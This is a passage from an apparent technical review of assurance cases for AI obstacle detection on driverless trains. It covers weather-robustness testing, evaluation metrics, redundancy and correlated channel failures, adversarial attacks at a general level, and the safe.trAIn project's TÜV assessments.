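The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low figure for night is a problem for LAISC because Schnitzer and colleagues give changes in brightness and contrast as their example of how to simulate different lighting. A darkened daytime photograph still has daytime shadows and lacks headlight beams.

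Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial disturbances can reliably replace real ones for comparing networks, but VR3.2 needs an absolute score for one network. If every network scored 0.20 lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1, but a detector that passed with 0.80 in artificial fog would score 0.60 in real fog.

One likely reason for the poor result in fog is distance. The disturbances in this study are two-dimensional, which means that the program does not take into account how far away each object is. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky, and contrast falls exponentially with distance:

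remaining contrast = 0.05^(distance / visibility)

With a visibility of 500 metres, an object 80 metres away keeps 62% of its contrast, while one 560 metres away keeps 3.5%. Adding the same haze to the whole image would therefore make the test too hard for nearby track and far too easy for the distant track that matters to a fast train. Developers can simulate haze more realistically if they know the distance to each pixel, for instance from lidar.

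### A real site with artificial rain and fog

Physical rain and fog on a test site avoid some of these problems. *SynRailObs*, the collection of pasted obstacles described earlier, comes with such a test. Its developers, Qiushi Guo and Jason Rambach, trained obstacle detectors on composite images. The 10,000 backgrounds came from videos filmed on moving trains in five countries in sunny, rainy and snowy weather. They then tested the detectors at a site in Chengdu in China, with a camera 4 metres above the ground, real obstacles such as people, rocks and branches, and machines that produced rain and smog. These are the mAP scores, out of 100, at an IoU of 0.5:

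| Condition | YOLOv5-s | NanoDet | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.7 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 52.4 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 38.9 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 46.8 |
| Dark | 31.8 | 30.7 | 29.1 | 34.1 |

Guo and Rambach consider scores below 50 unacceptable for safety-critical use. If 50 were the threshold for every condition, YOLOv5-s would pass in normal conditions and rain but fail in fog and darkness. No detector would meet VR3.2. Faster R-CNN would also fail in rain, by 0.3 points.

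The mAP threshold of 50 is only an illustration. It does not correspond to any particular miss rate, and nobody has derived it from an acceptable risk. Guo and Rambach suggest that the detectors did badly in fog and darkness because the training backgrounds included too few such scenes. If so, better training data may improve them.

The more serious limitation is that the site is only 80 metres long. A train braking at 1 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 45 km/h, but from 120 km/h it needs about 560 metres. Even within the site, the mAP of a larger version of YOLOv5 dropped from 72.4 for obstacles within 15 metres to 43.7 for those between 60 and 75 metres away, which were less than 20 pixels in the image. With the same camera, an obstacle that measures 20 pixels at 70 metres would measure 2.5 pixels at 560 metres. A telephoto lens could enlarge it but would not restore the contrast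 lost in fog.

Guo and Rambach also report a more favourable result when the detectors classified whole 15-second videos by majority vote over 150 frames, with 92.7% to 97.2% classified correctly. Counting whole events is closer to what a safety target requires than counting boxes, but these figures combine missed obstacles with false alarms and are not broken down by weather. A train also has less time to decide, since at 100 km/h it travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds.

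### Training with simulated weather and adding sensors

The obvious remedy for a detector that fails in fog is to train it on foggy images. In *RailSafeNet*, Valach and Gruber (2025) trained segmentation networks on RailSem19 with three levels of image alteration, for a system that warns tram drivers about people and vehicles near the rails. The strongest level added simulated rain, fog, snow, sun flare and camera noise to the usual shifts, rotations and colour changes, and left only about 6% of the images unaltered.

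The four best set-ups they list all used this strongest level. The best reached an IoU of 0.65, compared with 0.576 for the network published with the dataset. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that simulated weather helped, because they also used a newer type of network, dropped ten of the 21 classes and cleaned up the masks afterwards. They also don't give separate scores for bad weather. Their scoring method ignores patches of up to about 12 by 12 pixels, which is reasonable for a slow tram but could leave out the distant track altogether for a fast train.

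Training on simulated weather can also make the test results misleading. If the developers use the same fog program for training and for VR3.2, the network may learn to work in that program's fog and still fail in real fog. They should at least use a different program for the test, and preferably some real foggy recordings as well.

Additional sensors can provide information that the camera lacks. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, and thermal infrared cameras detect the warmth of a person or animal at night. Guo and Rambach cite a railway lidar system that detects obstacles up to 500 metres away, which would be far enough for a train to stop from about 114 km/h. But the review *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) rates lidar as only moderately robust, because rain and dense fog affect it. Metal-detecting loops in the ground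 are among the most weatherproof sensors in the review, but they would not detect a child.

*SenseWeather* found in robot experiments that combining several sensors consistently worked better than cleaning up the camera image with software. A train would gain less from this if its sensors tended to fail at the same time. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 10% of obstacles in fog. They would both miss 1% of obstacles if their misses were independent, but 5% if the lidar also missed half of the obstacles that the camera missed. Fog weakens both sensors at once, especially for distant objects, so developers can't assume independence. Combining them helps more in darkness, which doesn't affect the lidar. A perturbation test of the combined system has to reproduce any effects that the sensors share, or it will exaggerate the benefit.

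### Searching for weaknesses nobody listed

VR3.2 covers only the conditions that somebody thought of. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the list is complete, so G3.3 requires a search for other conditions in which the detector does badly. In this search, which they call counterfactual analysis, the developers change one feature of a scene, keep everything else the same and see whether the result changes. This lets them answer questions such as "would the detector have found this person if she had been standing up?"

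Before doing this, they need to know which features are worth changing. The research organisation Fraunhofer developed a way to find candidates as part of safe.trAIn, which Weiß, Drabek and colleagues (2025) describe in their final report on the project. It works on a pedestrian detector as follows:

1. The software cuts every labelled person out of the test images.
2. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, compares each cut-out with descriptions such as "a person wearing a red jacket". This gives every person a list of attributes, such as age, clothing and behaviour, which the engineers have taken from the ODD.
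3. The software adds the detector's score for each person.
4. A search program looks for groups of people who share up to four attributes and whom the detector recognises much less well than average.

On RailSem19, the search identified the five weakest groups for a pedestrian detector. Because each group is described in words, a safety engineer can look for more images of such people or stage some. But a weak group shows only a correlation. If the detector often misses people in dark coats at dusk, the cause could be the coats, the light or something else the images share. Changing only the coat would show whether it is the cause.

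The search can flag groups that look bad only by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people, regardless of their attributes. It will miss four or more people in a group of 20 about 1.6% of the time, so a search through 1,000 such groups would turn up around 16 with at least four times the average miss rate. With ten attributes of three values each, there are 20,685 possible groups defined by up to four attributes, although most would contain few people or none. The developers need to check each suspicious group on new images.

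The search can also overlook real weaknesses. Weiß and colleagues report that CLIP worked well on synthetic images but clearly less well on real ones, including RailSem19. It recognised age and gender fairly reliably but had trouble with accessories and posture. Posture is one of the most important attributes on a railway, where a person may be crouching or lying across the rails. The search also covers only attributes in the ODD, so it can find unexpected combinations of known features but not a feature that nobody has named. Nor can it find a weakness that none of the images show. Valach and Gruber counted only 234 boxes around people in RailSem19. If one person in 1,000 adopts a posture that the detector can't recognise, there is a 79% chance that none of 234 people will be in that posture.

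A search that finds no failures therefore shows only that this method found none with these attributes and images. VR3.3 relies too heavily on such a result. It requires a minimum score on the images that the search produces, so a thorough search that uncovers many failures makes the requirement harder to meet than a superficial one does. A better requirement would also specify how thorough the search must be. Developers could test the search by, for example, training a detector without images of snow and checking whether the search finds that the detector fails in snow.

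Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of robustness among the concerns that existing tests can show to be sufficiently mitigated. But they list unreliability in corner cases (rare or extreme situations within the ODD) as a separate concern, and report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate its mitigation because that requires methods for identifying corner cases. G3.3 depends on much the same ability to find such cases. So even if tests for G3.2 are available, the robustness argument as a whole is no stronger than the search for unknown weaknesses.

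### Should the argument leave out deliberate attacks?

An adversarial attack is a change to the image data or the scene in front of the camera that is designed to mislead a network. VR3.1 requires only an approved argument that testing against such attacks is unnecessary. Schnitzer and colleagues justify this with the project's risk analysis, which found it extremely unlikely that an attacker would create such an image or object to take control of the train's behaviour. They add that even academics question the benefit of testing and strengthening networks against these attacks.

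The first reason is partly convincing. Someone who wants to harm a train has simpler ways to do it, which railways already guard against. Testing against one known attack also shows little about how the system would handle a new one, and a project with limited money may save more lives by improving detection in fog.

Railway cybersecurity researchers would still object to treating an attack like a rare fault. In *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems*, Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026) point out that fail-safe design assumes random, independent faults, whereas an attacker can choose the time and place and cause several failures together. A 1% miss rate over ordinary encounters gives no protection against someone who deliberately creates the kinds of encounters the system misses. Even a simple attack can have serious effects. In August 2023, someone stopped trains in Poland by misusing a radio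 command that required no authentication.

This evidence is indirect, because the Polish trains stopped safely and none of the incidents that Athar and colleagues describe involved a camera that recognises obstacles. They also note that attacks on the safety-critical core of a railway are still comparatively rare in the public record. But their review shows that past accidental faults are a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is. That likelihood can change quickly, for instance during a political conflict, while a train stays in service for decades.

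Research on physical attacks weakens the argument in another way. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) covers experiments in which specially designed patterns on real objects misled networks, often with high success rates. Such attacks work through the camera, so protecting the train's computers and radio links does not prevent them. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), few researchers had studied physical attacks on segmentation networks, the type used for the track detector, although some had shown that they were possible. The small number of studies is not evidence that the track detector is safe from such attacks.

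Alstom's engineers, unlike the safe.trAIn team, treat adversarial examples as part of robustness. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend methods that provide a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change to an image smaller than a certain size *c* can alter the network's output:

if ‖δ‖ < *c*, then *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, δ is the change and *f* is the network's decision. One way to get a certificate is to build the network so that its score can't change by more than *K* times the size of the change in the image. Suppose the network marks a pixel as track if its score is above zero. If the score is 0.6 and *K* is 1, no change to the image smaller than 0.6 can reverse the decision. If the certificate is too small, the train could fall back on another method or ask a person.

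A certificate covers every change up to the stated size, so it avoids the objection that testing against known attacks proves little. But that size is usually tiny. It is commonly measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. If an image has a million pixel values between 0 and 1 and each rises by 0.01, the total change is 10, far above the 0.6 in the example. A certificate for 0.6 would not cover a slight haze, let alone a large object placed in the scene. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore reasonably consider the practical benefit limited, at least for now. This casts doubt on a particular defence but does not make attacks irrelevant.

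VR3.1 may be acceptable for a research project that carries no passengers. It has an obvious gap for a train in service, because it requires the team that approves the argument to have expertise in safety, AI and the railway, but not in security. Athar and colleagues recommend a single assurance case in which safety and security specialists assess hazards and threats together. A revised VR3.1 could require a security specialist's approval and a new review whenever the threat changes. The developers could still decide not to test the track detector against attacks, but would have to say which other safeguards make that acceptable.

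## What does a good test score say about the safety of the whole train?

LAISC sets thresholds for scores such as mIoU, each of which measures one component. Whether the train stops in time also depends on where in the image the errors are, how early the system detects an obstacle and what the other components do.

### A nearly perfect mask on the wrong branch

Suppose the line divides at a switch 300 metres ahead, and the train will take the left branch. The label for the train's track covers 100,000 pixels. If the track is level and comes into view 10 metres ahead of the camera, only about 111 of those pixels lie beyond the switch. The track detector marks everything up to the switch perfectly, then follows the right branch and wrongly marks 111 pixels there. The overlap is 99,889 pixels and the combined area is 100,111, so the IoU is 0.998. The system would place a lorry on the left branch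 beside the track, and the train would not brake for it.

A second detector follows the correct branch but leaves ragged edges that miss 2% of the track pixels, so its IoU is 0.98. A developer who chose between the two by mIoU would pick the first detector, even though it is dangerous.

Something similar happens with real images. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* includes a test on vegetation, which matters because a bush between the rails can obstruct a train. The segmentation network DeepLabV3+, trained on RailSem19, had an IoU of 84.7 (out of 100) for vegetation in whole images but only 16.7 between the rails. The labels probably explain much of this gap, since RailSem19 does not label plants on the track as vegetation. After training on the benchmark's own labels, the same network scored 90.0 in whole images and 60.3 between the rails.

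Rustam Tagiew points out in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* that mAP rates box detectors on single images, not on the sequence a train records as it approaches an obstacle. IoU also treats errors in all directions alike, although a box half a metre too high is harmless and one half a metre too far to the side may wrongly show a person as off the track.

### LineAP: measuring errors in track widths

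The RAIL-BENCH team developed a score called LineAP for networks that draw rails as lines. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts the labelled and predicted rails into short segments, each as long as 2% of the image width.
2. It measures the gap between left and right rails at ten heights in the image and fits a straight line, which gives the track width in pixels at any height.
3. It matches a predicted segment to a labelled one if the two differ in direction by less than 10 degrees and the predicted segment passes close enough to the centre of the labelled one. Each segment can match only once.
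4. It counts unmatched predictions as false alarms and unmatched labels as misses, then calculates average precision as for boxes.

"Close enough" depends on the track width at that height:

allowed distance = max(α × track width, 5 pixels)

With α = 10%, the allowance is about 16 centimetres on the ground at any distance. Older line scores allow an error of a fixed number of pixels. Ten pixels is 2 centimetres where the track is 800 pixels wide and 40 centimetres where it is 40 pixels wide, so those scores are strictest close to the camera, where accuracy matters least.

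The 5-pixel minimum brings back part of this problem. If a camera shows a person 100 metres away as 40 pixels tall, then at 560 metres, the braking distance from 120 km/h, the track is only about 6 pixels wide and 5 pixels cover about 1.3 metres.

LineAP gives distant track more weight than IoU does, because it counts length instead of area. In the example, about 3.3% of each rail's length in the image lies beyond the switch, compared with 0.11% of the pixels. If only the train's own rails counted, the detector that follows the wrong branch would have a LineAP of about 0.93. But RAIL-BENCH also labels the rails of other visible tracks, so the rails of the wrong branch would count as correct detections. LineAP rates the position of the rails, regardless of which track the train will take. The benchmark therefore also uses ChamferAP, which compares complete lines.

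The benchmark's first results come from 500 test images, taken at different places from the training images. The networks in this table trained on RailSem19 and then on RAIL-BENCH:

| Network | LineAP, α = 3% | LineAP, α = 20% | LineAP, mean of five settings | ChamferAP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINet | 35.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| YOLinO | 51.9 | 66.5 | 59.2 | 21.5 |
| CLRNet | 49.4 | 62.5 | 55.9 | 34.9 |

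Of the networks compared, YOLinO is the best at placing short pieces of rail and the worst at joining them into whole rails, so which network ranks first depends on the score used. Even with an allowance of 32 centimetres, none of the networks reaches a score of 67.

In the object test, the best detector, DINO-DETR, had an mAP of 39.6 on mostly unobstructed objects of at least 2,500 pixels and 20.8 on all objects. At an IoU of 0.5, it scored 71.2 for people, 45.5 for road vehicles and 15.3 for bicycles. A person 40 pixels tall and 16 wide covers only 640 pixels, which is below the 900-pixel minimum for the middle level of difficulty, and the people a fast train needs to find appear even smaller.

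### Frames, people and encounters

A developer can count successes per frame, per object or per event, and the three counts may give completely different results. In a hypothetical test, a train approaches a person at 120 km/h ten times. The camera takes ten images a second, and labelling starts when the person is 600 metres away, so each encounter has 180 frames. If the brakes act at once, the train needs 556 metres to stop.

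| Detector | Frames in which it finds the person | People it finds at some point | People it finds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one frame in ten at random | 90% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Never finds one of the ten people | 90% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Finds everyone, but only from 540 m | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Only the last column bears directly on safe.trAIn's target for the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

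Even that column is too coarse for some purposes. The third detector detects the person 16 metres too late, and the train would hit them at about 20 km/h. Tagiew argues that missing an obstacle is a matter of degree, and gives the example of a train travelling at 130 km/h towards a car stranded on the line. If the system detects the car from 652 metres away, the train stops in time. If it detects the car from 590 metres, the train hits it at 40 km/h, the speed above which a German standard assumes that the car's driver dies. If it detects the car from 350 metres, the collision is severe, but the driver can hear the horn and has about 11 seconds to get out.

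He therefore proposes reporting the distance by which the system has detected *X*% of obstacles, together with the number of false alarms per hour. For unnecessary emergency braking, he cites an earlier German project's limit of one per 10,000 hours, and for the horn he suggests one per 100 hours. These measures suit an assurance case much better than mAP does, provided *X* is high enough. For a PFD of 1%, *X* has to be 99. A median detection distance of 700 metres would not show how the system performs in the worst 1% of encounters.

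### Working back from the brakes

A detection requirement can start from the train's speed *v*, its deceleration *a* and the time *t* that passes before the brakes take effect:

detection range = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The figures below assume a deceleration of 1 m/s², one second to collect ten images and two seconds for the brakes to respond.

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 seconds | Braking distance | Required detection range |
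|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 33 m | 62 m | 95 m |
| 80 km/h | 67 m | 247 m | 314 m |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 556 m | 656 m |
| 160 km/h | 133 m | 988 m | 1,121 m |

Checking ten images before braking can reduce unnecessary stops. A detector that wrongly reports an obstacle in one image out of 10,000 would stop the train 3.6 times an hour if every report triggered the brakes. If the train braked only when at least three of the last ten images contained a report, and false reports were independent, unnecessary stops would happen less than once in 200,000 hours.

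Under the same rule, a detector that finds the person in only 62% of frames can meet a PFD target of 1%. If misses are independent from frame to frame, it will find the person in fewer than three out of ten frames 0.86% of the time. But it has to reach that 62% rate at the start of the required range, between 656 and 622 metres from the person at 120 km/h. With the camera in the earlier example, the person is about 6 pixels tall at that distance.

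Repetition rescues a weak detector only if the misses do not share a cause. Let *q* be the share of encounters in which something, such as fog, hides the person in all ten frames:

PFD = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.86%

If *q* is 2%, the PFD is 2.8%, and no number of extra frames will bring it below 2%. Waiting for the view to improve doesn't help either, since the train covers 33 metres every second.

Persistent failures also make the safety target much harder to meet than random ones do. Raising the share of frames in which the detector finds the person from 62% to 65% halves the share of encounters lost to random misses, from about 1% to 0.5%. But an encounter in which every frame fails counts in full against the target. Developers would do better to look for the people the detector never finds than to raise its average by a few points.

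### What the rest of the system can contribute

No component has to meet the train's target alone. Thomas and Conrad list several architectural measures, including dissimilar detectors working in parallel. If three detectors each miss 10% of obstacles independently, and the train brakes whenever any one of them reports something, the system misses 0.1%. If two have to agree, it misses 2.8%. Compared with a single detector, braking on any report roughly triples the false alarms, while requiring two to agree removes most of them.

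A conventional program can also check a learned one, in what engineers call a doer-checker pair. For instance, the network might look for obstacles while a simple program checks whether lidar points rise above the known surface of the track. Engineers can develop the checker under the existing software standard, though it will catch only what its rule covers.

Software could expose the error at the switch by comparing the detector's mask with the route on a map. It would need to know the position of the switch, but Tagiew notes that the perception system rarely has to work this out from the image, because the information is usually available from elsewhere. The software would also need an accurate position for the train. Parallel tracks are often only about 4 metres apart, so an error of just over 2 metres can place the train on the neighbouring track.

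Monitors check the components while the train runs. Some detect inputs unlike the training data, such as the first snow of the year. Others compare the components' outputs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes tests on a simulated car that compare every pair of outputs from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the module that combines them. If the lidar and radar detect an object but the camera doesn't, the camera is probably at fault. If all of them miss the object, their outputs agree and the monitor detects no fault.

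A monitor also has to respond sensibly when it detects a failure. According to *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), detectors fail so often that a car would hardly be usable if it made an emergency manoeuvre every time. The paper's monitor constructs a plausible version of what the car may have missed and reacts only if that would endanger the planned route. This should be easier for a train because it cannot leave its track. It needs to react to a missed person between the rails, but not to one behind a platform fence.

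Redundancy and monitoring do not protect against every fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives low sun as a case where redundancy works, because the radar still measures distances while the camera is blinded. Redundancy works less well when a software fault freezes or delays the sensor data before the system combines it. When bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor, the symptoms may look like an ordinary cluttered scene, and a monitor designed for single faults may miss them.

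### Six channels for a slow freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues quantitatively analyse such an architecture for a GoA4 freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h. Their design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear.

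The assessment has five steps:

1. A fault tree works backwards from the hazard, an obstacle that the module does not report, to the combinations of faults that could cause it.
2. Statistical tests estimate how often each channel misclassifies an obstacle. For the network, this is the coupon collector's test described earlier.
3. A further test checks whether the two channels make their mistakes independently.
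4. A Markov model, which represents the module as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, gives the module's miss rate.
5. The three modules together give a hazard rate for comparison with the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The authors conclude from published reports that neither kind of channel currently gets below a miss rate of 2%. In their main example each channel misses 4%. Sensor and voter faults hardly matter, so the result is essentially a multiplication:

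one module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: 2/24 per hour × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The factor 2/24 assumes that the train meets an obstacle or degraded data twice a day. (The paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module alone, but its own figures yield 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This does not affect the final result.) With six mediocre channels, all using cameras, the train would be almost 300 times safer than required.

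The calculation covers only missed obstacles. Any of the six channels can stop the train by itself, so if each caused one false alarm in 10,000 hours, the train could make up to six unnecessary stops in that time. The paper relies on ANSI/UL 4600 for the errors of learned software, acknowledging that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults.

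The main weakness is that everything depends on the multiplication. Suppose all six channels fail together in a share *q* of encounters, for whatever reason, and are otherwise independent. The hazard rate is then 2/24 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹):

| Encounters in which all six channels fail together | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
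| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The system exceeds the limit if common failures occur slightly more than once in a million encounters. At one in a thousand, the rate is about 830 times what is allowed, and improving the individual channels would not bring it within the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues name fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes that the design cannot avoid. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images no longer contain discernible shapes and to raise a fault, which stops the train. That is plausible for very thick fog, but thinner fog can hide a person at braking distance while the nearby track remains clearly visible. The images then still contain discernible shapes, so no channel raises a fault, and all six may miss the person.

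For the remaining errors, they propose to identify the pixels that each channel relied on and to apply a chi-squared test, a standard test for statistical dependence, to the two sets. They report no results from it. The test may also measure the wrong thing. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the two sets will overlap even if the channels rarely fail together. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct. A follow-up, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), addresses the error rate of the network. A better estimate for one channel is useful, but it cannot establish that two channels fail independently.

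### Do real detectors fail independently?

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how strongly the errors of two neural networks correlate, using small images of handwritten letters and everyday objects. When both networks were trained on the same data, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74, and different architectures and starting weights barely changed it. Training them on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, but chi-squared tests still rejected independence in every case.

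If two channels have the same miss rate *p* and their errors have a correlation ρ, both miss an obstacle with this probability:

ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*) + *p*²

For *p* = 0.04 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 2.5% instead of 0.16%. Three such modules would exceed the freight train's limit twelvefold, even if they were independent of one another. Under the same assumption, the modules would meet the limit only if the correlation within each were no higher than about 0.23. A conventional channel probably has less in common with a network than a second network does, which favours Gleirscher's design. However, nobody has published the correlation for railway images.

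Different views of an object also help. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the average correlation was about 0.25. They caution that these toy examples do not apply directly to cameras and lidar.

Data from real roads are now available for that comparison. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. They were interested in when to trust which sensor, but their counts also allow a test of independence. The fourth column is the product of the two miss rates:

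| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both detectors miss distant objects more often, which accounts for part of the dependence in the last row. The dependence remains within every distance band, however, so other factors, such as small size or being partly hidden, must also make some objects hard for both to detect. Adding the camera is still worthwhile, because within 10 metres it reduces the miss rate from 15.6% for the lidar alone to 5.2%. A safety case that multiplied the two detectors' miss rates would underestimate the combined rate at 2.9%.

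These figures count single objects in single frames, many of them irrelevant to the car, so they are not failure rates per encounter. Cao and colleagues also did not separate the results by weather, and fog could make the dependence stronger.

Measuring independence does not reduce the testing needed either. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the freight train, this would mean roughly 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss.

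### Channels that learn from the same mistakes

Separate cameras and power supplies do not make two channels independent if their developers used the same data. If the labelling guide does not mention people lying across the rails and the annotators leave them out, every network trained on those labels may learn to ignore such people, whatever its architecture. The last row of the common-cause table shows the result if one obstacle in a thousand is of this kind and the conventional channels miss it too.

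The error can even pass from one kind of sensor to another. In the German lidar study described earlier, a camera network supplied the labels for training the lidar network. This saves a lot of work, but anything the camera network regularly overlooks is also missing from the lidar network's training labels. An assessor who saw two different sensors and two networks might not suspect that their errors are connected.

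Wrong labels in a shared test set are harder to notice, because the test cannot count a joint miss when both channels overlook a person nobody labelled. The measured correlation will then be too low. A conventional channel has the same problem if its developers adjusted it on those images, even though it never learned from the labels.

Shared synthetic data can produce both effects. If one simulator supplies the training images for every channel and its pedestrians always stand upright, all the channels may have trouble with someone crouching. If the simulator adds noise to the camera and the lidar independently, a test on its data will make their failures look more independent than they would be in real fog.

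Developers can reduce these risks by giving the channels different training images, annotators and simulators, and by having people label the joint test set from scratch. Gottschalk's results suggest that separate data will lower the correlation but not remove it. The fault tree should therefore include each labelling guide, dataset and simulator that more than one channel depends on, just as it would include a shared power supply.

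## How far have complete railway assurance cases got, and what would approval take?

Approval of a driverless train requires a single assurance case that combines the evidence on labels, synthetic data, robustness and redundancy. The safe.trAIn project built an example of such a case and had inspection companies assess it. They found the method promising, but the obstacle detection did not yet perform well enough, and much of the safety case did not convince them.

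### What became of the 22 concerns

Zeller and Schnitzer go through every concern on the project's list and explain how developers could deal with it. Their answers fall into five groups:

| Outcome | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Usable metrics and tests for the data or the model (7) | Discriminative bias in the data, inaccurate labels, insufficient data representation, inappropriate data splitting, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
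| Reviews, documentation and established development practice (8) | Inadequate ODD specification, poorly planned performance requirements, insufficient documentation, inappropriate transparency to stakeholders, untrustworthy data sources, missing data understanding, poor model design choices, integration issues |
| Tests of the software on its hardware or in the field (2) | AI-related hardware issues, operational data issues |
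| Not demonstrated (4) | Problems with synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant (1) | Concept drift |

The first three groups contain 17 of the 22 concerns. For these, Zeller and Schnitzer mostly report that suitable methods exist, not that the detector has passed tests. For operational data issues, for example, they suggest a test track or "shadow mode", in which the software runs on an ordinary train without controlling it.

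The four concerns remain undemonstrated for different reasons. Nobody has shown convincingly that the reality gap is harmless, and a method is needed for finding corner cases. Methods exist for detecting data drift, a change over the years in the images the train encounters, but the project did not apply them to its detector. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address uncertainty at all. Its architecture does pass uncertainty estimates from the detectors to the software that combines them, but these estimates are useful as evidence only if someone has checked their accuracy.

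Addressing all of these concerns except synthetic data requires a reliable monitor on the train that detects unfamiliar situations. The project developed parts of such a monitor, including PROWL, a method from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS for detecting objects outside the ODD without labelled examples of them. However, strange objects on the track are difficult to distinguish from harmless background, and a monitor that confused the two would stop the train constantly.

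Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant because the obstacles will not change much and people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is reasonable for people, but the project also lets the operator list which objects require a reaction. If the operator changes that list, the right response to the same image changes too, so the assurance case should at least cover such changes.

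### What the example safety case covered

*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a project that aimed to build a prototype and demonstrate the principle, not produce a complete safety case. The project covered detecting people on the track and detecting large objects that could endanger the passengers. The first version handled only people in ideal conditions, and later versions added sensors, monitors and large obstacles. The project ran three months longer than planned, until March 2025, partly because test data arrived late.

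The report also partly explains the target of 1% for the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The project found that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so it set a target per encounter instead of per hour. Its safety experts derived the 1% from event trees. Meller and colleagues equate this with SIL 2. They cite IEC 61508, where the SIL 2 band for such rarely needed functions runs from 0.1% to just under 1%, so the target is at the very edge of the band. They also cite a 1993 dissertation that puts a driver's probability of error at 1%. The agreement is encouraging, but they do not give the probabilities in the event trees, so outsiders cannot check the result. If each train encountered one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 100 trains that just met the target would miss about one a year.

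Meller and colleagues calculate the PFD as 1 minus the recall. This is correct only if they count encounters, not frames, and the detection comes in time.

For the system as a whole, the safety case follows the structure of EN 50129, with added material on AI. For the learned components, it uses diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which link each claim to its subclaims and evidence. The argument rests on five "pillars":

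- a development process built around the ODD and LAISC
- redundancy between different sensors and methods
- an understanding of why the components behave as they do
- tests with real and synthetic data
- monitoring in operation

As evidence, the partners implemented 20 metrics and analysed possible failures of four components: the camera, the track detector and two stages of sensor fusion. They also recorded real test data at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars. This evidence is unusually broad for a railway project, but the software generated validation reports automatically for only the track detector and one fusion stage.

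### What the TÜV assessors concluded

Three German inspection companies, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, took part in the project and assessed the safety case concept. According to Meller and colleagues, the assessment found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. Two of the companies' own reports are more critical.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. With braking at 1 m/s² and a three-second delay, a train could stop within that range from about 114 km/h. TÜV NORD also judged the evidence less mature than is normal for conventional software. Röhrig, reporting for TÜV Rheinland, writes that detection performance in the first tests was insufficient for the intended use. Neither he nor Meller and colleagues give a recall for the complete system,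 so it is unclear how far it was from the 1% target.

Röhrig also lists weaknesses in the argument:

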